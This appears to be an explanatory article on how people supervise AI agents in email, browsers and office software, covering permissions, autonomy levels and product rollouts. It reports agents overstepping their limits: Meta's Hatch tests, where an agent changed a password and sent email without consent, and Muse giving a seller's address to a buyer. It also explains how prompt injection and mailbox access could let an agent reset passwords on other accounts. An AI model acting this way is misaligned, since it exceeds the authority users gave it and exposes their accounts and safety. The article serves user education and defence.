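# Digital literacy and user oversight of AI agents in everyday software

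## What an AI agent in everyday software does, and what supervising it involves

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking a series of actions in other software, choosing each action itself. Since about 2024, companies have put agents into email programs, web browsers, home assistants and office suites, where people use them to sort mail, send messages, buy things and change settings. Delegation means giving an agent both a task and the authority to act on the user's behalf. The user keeps oversight, which is the ability to see what the agent does, judge it, and stop or correct it in time.

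Supervising an agent takes knowledge that few people needed to use a word processor, such as what a permission covers or which actions can't be undone. That knowledge is part of AI literacy, the skills a person needs to use AI systems and judge what they do. It is hard to say how many people have this knowledge, because much of the research on supervising agents has studied software developers, who know the technology better than most users.

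### Answering and acting

A chatbot asked how to postpone a meeting only returns text, and the user can spot any mistake before sending it to anyone. An agent with access to the calendar moves the meeting itself, so the other people invited may learn of a mistake before the user does. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 agent products, states that chatbots often cause harm through a person who acts on their output, while agents can cause it directly. Veronica Rivera, who teaches at Georgia Tech's School of Cybersecurity and Privacy, compared using an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list" in an October 2026 report on the news site KSL.

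Agents also differ from older kinds of automation. A mail filter that moves every message from one sender into a folder does the same thing each time, and its owner can read the rule it follows. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for programmers from the company that makes the Claude models, calls a system a "workflow" if programmers set its path in advance and an "agent" if the AI model directs the steps. Because the model directs an agent's steps, the user can't find out what it will do by reading a rule.

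### The loop

An agent is built around a large language model, the same kind of program that runs a chatbot. The model takes in text and generates text, and it can't open a mailbox on its own. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists three other components. The harness is the software surrounding the model, including the instructions and limits it runs under. Tools are the services the model can use, such as email or a calendar. The environment is the product the agent runs in, along with the files, websites and accounts it can reach.

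Take the request "clear my inbox and move Thursday's meeting". For the second half of it, the loop goes roughly like this:

1. Read the request. The harness passes the user's sentence to the model, along with standing instructions and a list of the available tools.
2. Look at the data. The model outputs a command to fetch Thursday's calendar entries. The harness runs it and adds the entries to the text in front of the model.
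3. Choose an action. From that text the model generates a next step, say moving the ten o'clock call to Friday at eleven.
4. Act through a tool. The step takes the form of a structured command that names an operation, an event and a new time. If the permissions allow it, the harness passes the command on and the calendar makes the change.
5. Read the result. The calendar returns a confirmation or an error (Friday at eleven clashes with something), and this too goes into the text.
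6. Repeat, until the task is done, the agent needs an answer from the user, or the harness reaches a limit such as a maximum number of rounds.

The result of each round shapes the next, so nobody can write out the whole sequence beforehand. Anthropic gives the example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no information about the cap, so it asks the user whether to fetch the company's expense policy before trying again. Because each round depends on the last, an early error can also affect everything after it. Whatever the agent reads is added to the same text as the user's request, so a sentence in a stranger's email can work as an instruction. Security researchers call this problem prompt injection.

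Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write that the loop is easy to draw but hard to validate. The model has to pick the right subgoal, fill in the command correctly, recognise an incomplete result and stop for the right reason. Even a correct command may not have been authorised.

### One request, from access to undo

Suppose the request comes from Ruth, who runs a small shop. She has 412 messages in her inbox, and her calendar for Thursday shows a call with a supplier at ten and a staff meeting at three. She types the seven-word request into the assistant panel of her email program.

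Ruth's supervision of the agent began earlier, when she connected it to her accounts. Each permission lets the agent read certain data or take certain kinds of action. In Anthropic's own apps, users can set an action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so that the agent can read the calendar freely but has to ask before it sends an invitation. "Always allow" covers future actions without asking again, including ones the user didn't have in mind. A permission is also usually broader than the task. To find the newsletters, Ruth's agent needs to read her mail, which includes the letters from her bank.

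The instruction itself leaves out most of the details the agent needs. "Clear" could mean archive, delete or mark as read. There are two meetings on Thursday. Ruth hasn't said when the meeting should take place instead, or who should tell the supplier. People who work with agents all day have the same difficulty. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers said they couldn't always tell in advance how much detail an agent needed, and that agents often miss things that are obvious to a person.

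Some products show a plan before the agent acts. Ruth's plan might be to archive 380 newsletters and notifications, delete 20 advertisements, leave 12 messages from people, move the supplier call to Friday at eleven, and email the supplier. If she meant to move the staff meeting instead, she can catch the mistake before the agent makes any changes. Anthropic added a plan view to Claude Code, its agent for programmers, because users sometimes stop paying attention when a prompt appears for every step. The user can edit the plan and approve it as a whole. But the agent may depart from the plan if it gets a result the plan didn't allow for.

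An approval prompt asks the user to accept or refuse a single action before the agent takes it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, recommends such a prompt when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. It calls for an explicit rule for actions such as deletion and messages to outsiders. Under that advice, Ruth's agent would archive newsletters without asking but stop for approval before emailing the supplier. The prompt helps her only if it shows the text of the email and the new time, because she can't judge the action from "Send message?" alone.

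While the agent is acting, Ruth can watch it, pause it, or do something else, though how much control she has depends on the product. In public documentation up to the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found a pause or stop control for 20 of the 30 agents. They also found that users couldn't easily steer two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and the one from Browser Use, until the agent had finished. Even the expert developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent at work, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that were soon over.

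When the agent finishes, it reports, "Done. I archived 380 messages, deleted 20 and moved your meeting." The agent's model generates that summary too. Many products also offer a trace, a record of the agent's steps. Zhu and Cai argue that a check must compare the actual state of things with what the user asked for, since asking the same model whether it succeeded proves little. For Ruth, that means opening Friday in the calendar and looking through the deleted mail.

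What Ruth can still undo depends on the action. An action is reversible if the user can undo its effects. Archiving is reversible, and so is deletion until the program empties the trash. The email to the supplier is not, because Ruth can send a correction, but the supplier has read the first message and may have rearranged his Friday. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's own model to classify close to a million individual actions by agents that other firms had built on Claude. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But nearly half of the classified actions were in software engineering, where programmers routinely keep old versions. The share is probably higher for an email assistant, which exists partly to send messages.

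The same mistake becomes harder to fix as the request moves along. Ruth can specify the right meeting with two words in the instruction or perhaps a click in the plan, but once the email has gone, she has to apologize. The developers in the Microsoft study had also learned this, and they put effort into planning so they would have less to repair later.

### Oversight, trust and reliance

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. People may have these mechanisms without being able to use them. Ruth's program may have a working stop button, for example, but she may have no way of knowing when to press it. And unlike a factory inspector, whose only job is to inspect, Ruth delegated her inbox so that she would have less to do with it,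 yet the agent's prompts bring her back to it.

That doesn't mean she has to approve every step. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and points out that experienced Claude Code users let more actions through without approval but interrupt the agent more often. This suggests that they are paying attention. However, the number of interruptions doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments, and most of these users are doing software work.

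Trust is Ruth's belief that the agent will do what she wants. Reliance is what she does with that belief, such as accepting the plan without reading it. She may trust the agent and still check its work out of habit, or distrust it and click "approve" because a customer is waiting. A survey answer about trust therefore doesn't measure how people behave. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is at the task in hand, which can vary within one request. For example, an agent may be excellent at spotting newsletters but poor at guessing which meeting someone means. Over-reliance is accepting an action or a result that is wrong.

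### Five levels of autonomy

Developers partly decide how much of this supervision falls to the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Autonomy in this sense is separate from capability, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult the user before each action. The paper names its five levels of autonomy after the role left to the user.

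| Level | User's role | Ruth's inbox at this level | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Ruth works through the mail herself and calls on the agent for single jobs, such as summarising a long thread | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Ruth and the agent divide the work; she can edit its part or take over at any point | Operator, OpenAI's browser agent |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does most of the work and asks for her preferences; she requests changes but can't take over | Gemini Deep Research, Google's tool for compiling reports |
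| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to her only when it gets stuck or reaches a consequential step, such as the email to the supplier | ChatGPT Agent, stopping for approval at a shop's checkout |
| 5 | Observer | The agent runs by itself; Ruth can read its log or switch it off | An office agent that starts on each new email and asks for no approval |

Feng and colleagues placed the first three examples on the scale, based on the products as of June 2025. Their level 5 examples were research systems. The last two rows draw on Staufer and colleagues, who applied the scale to products on sale and mostly had to give a range. They put ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4, and office agents triggered by an event such as a new email at levels 3 to 5. A single chat window can answer questions at level 1 and take actions on websites at level 4. They note that users may therefore fail to anticipate which request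 will have consequences outside the window.

Level 1 is a borderline case because a tool that waits for the user to decide each step hardly chooses its own next action. The Index included only products at level 2 or above.

Zhu and Cai object to ranking agents on a single ladder of autonomy because it hides what matters most for usefulness and risk. They would ask separately what changes the agent may make and on whose authorisation, how long its task and memory last, and how directly its actions affect the real world. The objection is a strong one, though Feng and colleagues anticipate part of it. They distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act, and describe an agent that runs unsupervised all day with nothing but a calculator, which has high autonomy but low agency. Ruth can learn her own role from an agent's level, but she needs the list of permissions to judge the risk. A level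 5 agent that can only label messages is a smaller worry for her than a level 4 agent that can send mail in her name.

### The ironies of automation

At the higher levels, the user mainly watches and occasionally intervenes. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the problems with this arrangement in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may take over as an inexperienced one, just when something is wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get that feel. Even a highly motivated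 person can't keep up visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. And if the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, asking the operator to check those decisions is, in Bainbridge's words, an "impossible task".

Mitchell and colleagues believe that AI agents are repeating this pattern. Much of the evidence in their position paper concerns chatbots and coding, so it applies to email only by analogy. Problems in an inbox also rarely develop within seconds, as they can in a chemical plant, so Ruth can take an hour to look into one. But the loss of running knowledge seems likely to carry over. People who answer their own mail know, without trying, who is waiting for what. After three months of leaving the supplier's questions to the agent, Ruth would have to read back through the archive to tell whether Friday at eleven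 is a sensible time to offer him.

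## How agents arrived in email, search, homes and office software

Assistants like Ruth's are new. In 2024 the AI in most email programs could summarise a thread or draft a reply, but the user still had to press "send". By October 2026 several companies offered agents that send the message themselves. Many of these changes came in ordinary product updates, so people who never looked for an agent may find one in a program they have used for years.

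### Email

Anthropic's Gmail integration for Claude went through the whole change. At first Claude could only search and read. Anthropic told users in an older help page, *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar integrations*, that Claude couldn't create or modify emails or calendar events. Anyone who wanted to use Claude's wording had to copy it into Gmail, and would probably read it while doing so.

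Anthropic gave Claude the ability to send email in August 2026. 9to5Google noted that Claude, when asked to answer an email, can now send a reply the user has never seen, although users decide whether it needs their approval first. Anthropic's current help page, *Use Google Workspace connectors*, also lists forwarding mail, deleting calendar events and sharing files from Google Drive. By default, Claude asks before taking such actions, except in Auto mode, where an automated check reviews them instead. Claude can move mail to the trash but can't permanently delete it, according to Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks*.

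TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* reported that only paying customers would get this, but Anthropic's own page, which is the better guide here, lists the Google connections as available to all users.

OpenAI has added mail services to ChatGPT one at a time, and what ChatGPT can do varies by service. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI let people connect Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* mention finding emails, catching up on an inbox, checking a schedule and updating calendar events, but not sending mail. For Microsoft's Outlook, OpenAI's help index, *ChatGPT*, lists changing contacts and working in shared and delegated mailboxes, which belong to a team or to someone else. People who switch mail providers therefore can't assume that ChatGPT will be able to do the same things in the new mailbox.

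### Search and browsers

In late 2025 Adam Febery, a security manager at the company Kocho, described the AI in mainstream browsers in TechRadar's *AI browsers are rewriting the rules. Is your security keeping pace?* Users could click the Copilot icon in Microsoft Edge to summarise a page, translate a paragraph or draft an email. Google was adding similar functions to Chrome with Gemini, its AI model. These functions produce text that the user can read and ignore. Febery worried about the next step, browsers that act across a person's email, cloud storage and files, because a prompt injection on one web page could then affect all three.

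From August 2025, some subscribers could ask Google Search to look for an available restaurant table, though they still made the booking themselves. In January 2026, Google gave paying Chrome users in the United States a feature that clicks through websites for them.

Smaller competitors and AI companies moved faster. Perplexity released Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, in July 2025. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July (MacRumors, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Can Complete Tasks For You*, 2025). It worked on its own virtual computer, and paying users had to pick "agent mode" from a menu to start it. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI promised that the agent would ask permission before "actions of consequence" and that the user could interrupt it or take over the browser.

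OpenAI's browser, Atlas, followed in October 2025, with agent mode as a preview for paying users. Atlas visibly separated answering from acting, though not completely. People asked questions in a sidebar, and OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* told them to switch to agent mode if they wanted ChatGPT to click and navigate. But OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* said ChatGPT might also respond to a question by offering to open tabs and start clicking.

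Neither product lasted long. OpenAI retired Atlas on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after its release. The company gave users about 30 days to save their bookmarks and directed them to the ChatGPT desktop app or a Chrome extension (OpenAI, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*). ChatGPT agent is also gone, and its help page (OpenAI, *ChatGPT agent*) refers people to its successor, ChatGPT Work, which handles longer tasks across connected apps. On a desktop computer, ChatGPT Work can also use local files and a built-in browser (OpenAI, *ChatGPT for your most ambitious work*).

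A lesson on supervising Atlas, written at its launch, was therefore obsolete within a year. Users also lost the "agent mode" label, which signaled that ChatGPT was about to act. ChatGPT still has separate Chat and Work areas, but the plugins that connect it to other accounts run in Chat too, so neither name gives the same warning.

### Home assistants

Voice assistants took actions long before email programs did. For about a decade people have told a speaker to switch on a lamp or set a timer, and the speaker has matched the words to a fixed command. Newer assistants choose their own steps. When Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025, it gave the example of a broken oven, for which the assistant would find a repair service on a website, arrange the visit and report back, all without the owner's supervision. Google began replacing the older assistant on its home speakers with Gemini in October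 2025. Apple has been slower. In June 2024 it announced a version of Siri that could act inside apps, but it postponed the release in March 2025.

An agent can now reach the home without a smart speaker. Meta's Muse, released in September 2026, connects to the apps that control smart home devices, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse AI agent*. In the same month, OpenAI gave voice conversations in ChatGPT access to the user's plugins, so a spoken request can start a task in a connected account. The written responses appear in the chat, but a person who is cooking or driving may not read them until later.

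### Office software and operating systems

Microsoft began selling businesses Copilot for its office programs in November 2023. In January 2025 it added Copilot to its consumer subscriptions and raised the price. Google added Gemini to its standard Workspace plans for businesses the same month. Both additions gave customers AI as part of a subscription they already had.

Much of this early office AI drafted and summarised text, while newer agents work directly in the file. Claude can edit Google Docs, Sheets and Slides in a pane beside the chat while the user types in the same document. Anthropic advises people to check the result if the file is busy. In a shared document, colleagues may see a wrong figure as soon as the agent enters it.

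OpenAI's workspace agents carry out tasks for a whole team. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*, they have their own files and a lasting memory, and they can work inside Slack, a workplace messaging program. OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for Enterprise and Business* explains that an agent can have its own shared connection to an account, so the employee who runs the agent doesn't have to sign in to that account. This saves time, but people usually find out which account a program will use when they sign in.

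Since 29 September 2026, a change in a connected app has also been able to start a ChatGPT automation. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT prepares a summary whenever new information arrives in a channel the user has asked it to follow. The user gives the instruction once, perhaps weeks before the agent acts on it.

The makers of operating systems, which all of these programs run on, have been more cautious. In late 2025 Microsoft began testing agents in Windows behind a setting that was off by default and that only an administrator could turn on. On 2 October 2026 Apple announced new controls for the Mac because agents were accessing mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding", as KSL quoted the company. These controls could give Mac users a second set of permissions, in addition to the agent's own.

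### Muse and dots

Two products from September 2026 connect to all of these kinds of software. Both are personal agents, meaning each works for one person across many accounts and keeps running after that person closes the app.

Meta launched Muse in the United States on Tuesday 8 September. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) appeared that day. The Associated Press text in Business Standard's *Meta launches personal AI agent 'Muse' to help with everyday tasks* (2026), published the next morning in India, also gives Tuesday as the launch day. The Indian Express printed "Tuesday, September 9", but the 9th was a Wednesday. Some accounts give 22 September instead. That date probably comes from Meta's Connect conference, where Mark Zuckerberg presented his own Muse two weeks after the launch. Meta's *Save the Date* had set the conference for 23 and 24 September.

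Adults can message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp. It sends emails, books travel, fills in forms and negotiates prices. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) states that users choose which apps it connects to and whether it can send email or only read it. Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and a second agent, Sentinel, must approve anything that goes out to the internet. If a service has no official connection, Muse can use its website through a browser.

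Meta seems to have had reasons for the questions. Kumari's *How AI agent risks are moving from developer sandboxes to consumers* relays reports from the news site The Information about tests of an agent codenamed Hatch, apparently the same product. During these tests on Meta employees, the agent changed the password of a health-tracking account without consent, sent an email without permission, and moved travel points into a hotel account when it was supposed to do something else. Meta then built what The Information called a "hard gate", which makes the agent stop for approval before certain actions. These reports are second-hand and describe a test version, but they involve the kinds of everyday accounts Muse now handles.

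OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September. A dot has its own cloud computer and takes on continuing work, such as noticing that someone hasn't sent an invoice and preparing it for approval. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act* (2026) reports that dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps. A setting called Custom Rules lets the user decide which actions the dot may take alone, which need approval and which it can't take at all. Without an assigned task, a dot does research through read-only connections, so it can read a mailbox but can't send from it. Since 28 October, some American subscribers have been able to text their dot, which also texts them first if it finds something it treats as relevant.

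### What each agent may do by default

The table sets out the position in late October 2026 for agents that people connect to accounts they already have.

| Agent | What it may do without asking again | How it is set at the start | Who can limit it or switch it off, and where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Gmail, Calendar and Drive, from Anthropic | In Auto mode: send, reply and forward, unless an automated check flags the action | Asks before each such action outside Auto mode; the user must first connect a Google account | The user, under "Connectors" in the chat's plus menu; at a company, the account's owner, in the organisation settings |
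| ChatGPT with connected apps, from OpenAI | Depends on the level chosen, from nothing at all to every supported action | Apparently "Allow low-risk actions", unless another setting overrides it | The user, in Settings under "Apps" or "Plugins"; at a company, an administrator |
| ChatGPT workspace agents, from OpenAI | Change, send or delete content, if write actions are set to "Never ask" | Asks before every write action | Administrators, who decide who may create agents and which tools they use |
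| Muse, from Meta | Browse and work on a task in the background; more if the user picks "always allow" | Asks before emails and purchases; the user chooses each connection | The user, who can change or disconnect each service |
| Dots, from OpenAI | Research through read-only connections, plus whatever the Custom Rules permit | The user has to create one; off for Enterprise customers | The user, through ChatGPT's app controls; at a company, an administrator |

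*Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four permission levels for connected apps. With "Always ask", ChatGPT asks even before reading. "Allow read actions" allows only reading without asking, and "Allow all actions" removes the extra prompts. "Allow low-risk actions" applies "when no account, workspace, app, or connection policy overrides it". OpenAI doesn't call this level the default, though the wording suggests it is, so users who want to be certain have to check their settings.

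Turning an agent off can also take more than one step. If Ruth changed ChatGPT's permission for her mail to "Always ask", ChatGPT would ask her more questions but stay connected to the account. She would have to use a separate control to disconnect the account. Claude's connection to Google has two off switches, one in Claude and one in the Google account settings.

Most of these presets are fairly careful, at least about sending and buying, but they are only the initial settings. A user can loosen them with a single click by granting a standing permission. One man who was selling a keyboard through Muse did this when he chose "always allow" without realising that it covered his home address.

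### Three routes of arrival

Many people get an agent because a product they already use gains a feature. Anthropic's Gmail connection could already read customers' email, and in August it became able to send email too. Such changes are easy to miss. OpenAI's release notes have 16 entries for 29 September 2026, and the one announcing that an outside event can start an automation comes between an entry on signing in to other websites and one on usage allowances. Users might also gain a feature in the middle of a task. If someone asks Claude to edit a Google file while the connection is off, Claude prompts them to turn it on and then continues with the request. Because the person is thinking about the file, they may give the new permission little attention.

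A changed default takes effect without the user doing anything. A default is the setting that applies until someone alters it, and many people never do. The company may give the agent more freedom without renaming the setting, or it may add an exception, as Anthropic did when it limited its statement that Claude asks for approval by default to use "outside Auto mode". The meaning of a category can also change. A ChatGPT user who allows "low-risk actions" has accepted OpenAI's judgement of what is low-risk, and OpenAI could presumably revise that judgement under the same label, so that the user's earlier choice authorises new actions.

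Companies don't turn on every feature by default, and in two cases OpenAI was stricter about the product that could do more damage. OpenAI's October notes include a feature for programmers that suggests the user's next message. It is on by default, but a suggestion has no effect until the user sends it. Dots, which can take actions, are off by default for Enterprise customers.

At work, the employer often decides which agent features employees can use. An owner of a company's Claude account must enable the Google connections before any employee can use them, and also decides whether employees may let Claude send mail without asking each time. The company's Google administrator may have to approve Claude separately. Employees can end up with less choice but more protection than they have at home. In ChatGPT, for example, a private user may get "Always allow" as a lasting option for connected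 apps' actions, but members of a company workspace don't.

The employer's settings can also leave gaps that employees can't see. OpenAI warns administrators that controls on an app's direct actions don't necessarily restrict information that ChatGPT has already copied from the app. If a colleague builds a workspace agent and sets it to "Never ask", the people who run it later are using a setting they didn't choose. Someone who uses the same assistant at home and at work may get a prompt in only one of those places for the same kind of email.

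Muse and personal dots don't fit neatly into any of these routes, because people sign up for them on purpose. But the agent's powers grow after sign-up with each connection the user adds.

### How many people use agents, and what they know about them

In *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users, the largest figure in circulation, but it didn't say how many of them had ever let the software act in another account. Far fewer people could get a dot at launch, when OpenAI offered dots only to adults on certain paid plans and not to Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

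Muse is free for basic use, and its early growth was fast. The Associated Press report on KSL says downloads "skyrocketed", and Digital Trends says the app dominated the charts in September, but neither gives a number. At the launch, Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) described agents as popular with programmers but not yet widely used, and a few weeks of downloads don't show that this has changed. Someone who downloads an agent may also give it very little to do. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that its writer had used Muse for several weeks and had connected only two accounts from outside Meta, for restaurant bookings and music.

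Plainer features may matter more than the agents with names and cartoon faces. ChatGPT's iCloud connection, which can change a calendar entry, is available on every plan, including the free one. If software commonly comes to act on users' behalf, it may do so through small functions like this one, which people are less likely to think of as agents.

It is harder to say how many people know what their software can do. A survey that asked only whether an email program contains AI would not measure this, because the answer would be yes whether the program summarises messages or answers them. Two cases from September 2026 show that people can know a program contains AI without knowing what it can do. One is that of the keyboard seller, Matt Robb, who makes videos about technology. In the other, Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine, installed the Muse app on his Mac and found that it had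 copied his text messages, though he was certain he had refused it access. Meta replied that this can happen only after a user turns on two settings, one in the Mac's security options and one in Muse.

Nobody has publicly settled whether Aten or Meta is right. If Aten is right, the agent read messages without permission, and if Meta is right, he gave permission without noticing. In either case, Aten, who writes about technology for a living, didn't know what his agent could read. Two public complaints don't show how common such surprises are, though less experienced users probably have at least as many. Both men knew that they had installed an agent and whose accounts it was using, but an employee who asks a workspace agent for a report in Slack may see only the finished report and not know whose accounts the agent used.

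## Giving an agent access to accounts and data

An agent can't do anything in a user's accounts until the user gives it access. Users do this in a few clicks, often before seeing the agent work, and the access can last for months. What they allow at this stage limits what the agent can do later. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to send email can't send a mistaken one, even if it badly misreads a request.

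### The connection screen and the token

Suppose Ruth wants Muse to look after her shop's mailbox, which is with Gmail. She looks for Gmail among Muse's connectors, Meta's name for links to other services. Large services such as Google mostly handle the next steps through a standard called OAuth:

1. The agent's app sends Ruth's browser to a page that belongs to Google. She signs in there, so the app doesn't receive her password.
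2. Google shows a consent screen, which names the app and lists the permissions it wants, for example to read her mail or to send mail for her.
3. If she accepts, Google gives the app a token, a long string of characters that stands in for her password. Google keeps a record of the permissions attached to the token and refuses any request that goes beyond them.
4. The app presents the token whenever the agent needs something from the mailbox. It usually gets a second token for renewing the first, so the agent can come back at four in the morning next Tuesday without a new sign-in.

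A token gives an agent access to only certain data and functions in an account, and the service that issued it can cancel it without changing the user's password.

Where a website has no official connection, an agent may have to sign in with its owner's username and password. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) describes a secure store for these details, which lets Muse complete an authorised action without the AI model seeing the password. That should stop the model from repeating the password in a message, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do once it has signed in. In Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*, Rishi Bhargava objects to agents signing in as their owners. He would give each agent its own identity, with only the permissions its task needs. The idea is sensible, though Bhargava has a commercial interest in it because he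 co-founded Descope, which sells identity security.

Some connections involve no consent screen. If a person signs up for Muse with an existing Meta account, Meta automatically connects any Facebook, Instagram and Threads accounts in the same Accounts Center, where Meta groups a person's logins. Starry Hope's *Meta Muse on Omarchy Linux as a Web App* (2026), a guide from a small how-to site, points out that people can avoid this by signing up with an email address that no other Meta account uses.

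Once connected, the agent also builds up a memory. Muse saves what it treats as important so that the user doesn't have to repeat it, and Meta lets people read and edit these notes. The memory holds some of what the agent read in Ruth's mail today, and it is separate from the token, which lets the agent read her mail again tomorrow.

Who enforces a limit also matters. If Google issues a read-only token, Google will block any attempt by the agent to send a message. If the token allows sending and Ruth has told Muse to ask her first, she depends on Meta's software to stop and ask. Both limits can appear as choices in a settings menu, and she may not be able to tell which kind she has.

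### Reading, drafting, sending, spending and deleting

Even read-only access to a mailbox, which seems the mildest permission because it changes nothing, exposes years of material that the owner no longer thinks about. In Mint's *I tried Meta’s Muse AI agent*, the reviewer connected her personal Gmail as "read only", and Muse found a dentist's bill she had forgotten. It had looked through her mail without a specific request, which Meta describes as a normal part of connecting an email account. As Engadget points out, an agent with this access can also see any ID, tax document or medical record the owner has emailed to someone. It can see what friends and family wrote too, and they never agreed to that, as Rivera told KSL.

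Drafting is the safest way to let an agent write, because a person still has to press "send". But it can be hard to grant on its own. In Gmail, the permission that lets outside software create drafts has traditionally let it send them as well. If an agent's maker promises that it will only draft, that limit may therefore be enforced by the maker's software rather than Google's.

An agent with permission to send messages can write in the user's name to people who may not know that software is writing to them. This permission usually covers a type of message, such as emails or marketplace replies, but does not specify the content, which the agent's model generates later.

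Meta is stricter about spending. It requires approval for each purchase, so a Muse user can't give a standing permission to buy. The user also chooses how to pay. Muse prompted Mint's reviewer to connect Link, a service that gives the shop a one-time card number instead of the real one, but she took over the agent's browser and typed in her card number herself. Both methods give the agent less access than connecting a credit card account, which would also show it every past transaction, as Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto's Faculty of Information, told KSL. A rule about purchases doesn't cover every way of losing money, however. An agent selling something for a user can accept too low an offer, and the rule doesn't apply because the user isn't buying anything.

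Deleting a message can mean moving it to the trash or erasing it permanently. In Gmail, Claude can move messages to the trash but can't erase them permanently, as the last section described. People who want an agent to tidy their mail need to know which kind of deletion they are allowing.

The user decides which kinds of action to permit and how long a permission lasts. When Starry Hope tried out Muse's settings in October 2026, the general defaults for connected apps and for the web were both set to the less strict option, "Ask for some actions". With this setting, Muse asks before taking actions in connected apps that may share the user's information or make important changes. Engadget's *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* cautions that this relies on Meta's AI to recognise which actions are low-risk, and suggests "Always ask" for people who doubt that it can.

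When Muse does prompt the user, it shows a card with some of the five choices below. The middle column follows the wording of Meta's help page, as Starry Hope quotes it. The last column applies each choice to a seller whose agent is about to answer a buyer.

| Choice | What it allows | What the seller has agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Allow once | This action, this time | One message to one buyer |
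| Allow for this task | This type of action until the task is over | Every message the agent sends as part of the sale |
| Allow for this site | This type of action on this website from now on | Every message on the marketplace's website, in later sales too |
| Always allow | This type of action in this connected service from now on | Every message to every future buyer |
| Deny | Nothing, this time | No message for now, though the agent may ask again |

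Even the narrower choices can allow a lot. When Starry Hope asked Muse a research question, the permission card named one website as the starting point. After Starry Hope pressed "Allow", Muse visited every site it needed without showing a second card. Pressing "Deny" also blocks less than people might expect. Muse responded by asking whether to try again differently, and the guide warns that it may propose another way to reach the same page.

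### Why a mailbox opens other accounts

Most online accounts let the owner reset a forgotten password by email. The service sends a message to the owner's address, and whoever opens it can choose a new password. Many services also email a short code to confirm a login. Both methods are secure only if the owner alone can read the mailbox.

An agent with access to the mailbox breaks that assumption. If it also has a web browser, it could request a new password for a shop account, open the message that arrives, and sign in as the owner, all without permission to send email. Ruth might think carefully before letting an agent send mail but hardly at all before letting it read mail, even though read access could let it into her other accounts.

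For this reason, Bhargava puts email first among the things people should hesitate to hand over, ahead of passwords and payment details. He told Tom's Guide that agents are already resetting passwords, but gave no example. In reported tests, Meta's agent Hatch changed the password of a health-tracking account without consent. This suggests that his worry is realistic, though it isn't clear that the agent used email to do it.

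Meta says that Muse ignores one-time codes and password-reset links in a connected mailbox. This is the right protection to build, but the description is Meta's own, and users can't easily check that the filter works. It has to recognise these messages even though each service words them differently.

People can also keep the agent out of their main mailbox. Engadget has heard of users who set up a separate Gmail account for their agent. Ruth could forward her suppliers' messages to such an account and leave her bank's messages in the old one. The agent would then have less information about her and be less useful, and she would have to remember to forward messages. A phone app that generates login codes would keep those codes out of her main mailbox, but password resets would still arrive there.

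### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, the Toronto keyboard seller from the last section, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) quotes him as saying he "kind of went into it like a guinea pig". One of the items was a Logitech keyboard, listed at 15 Canadian dollars according to NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, which worked from Robb's screenshots.

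During setup, Muse prepared a template for replies to buyers. It contained a pickup address that Robb had entered. Muse then asked for permission to send such messages, either once or always, and Robb chose "allow always".

Muse accepted a buyer's offer below the asking price. Messages to the buyer from Robb's account included the pickup location for the keyboard. The buyer replied that he would try to come that night and later said he would arrive between eight and ten, but Robb knew nothing about the arrangement.

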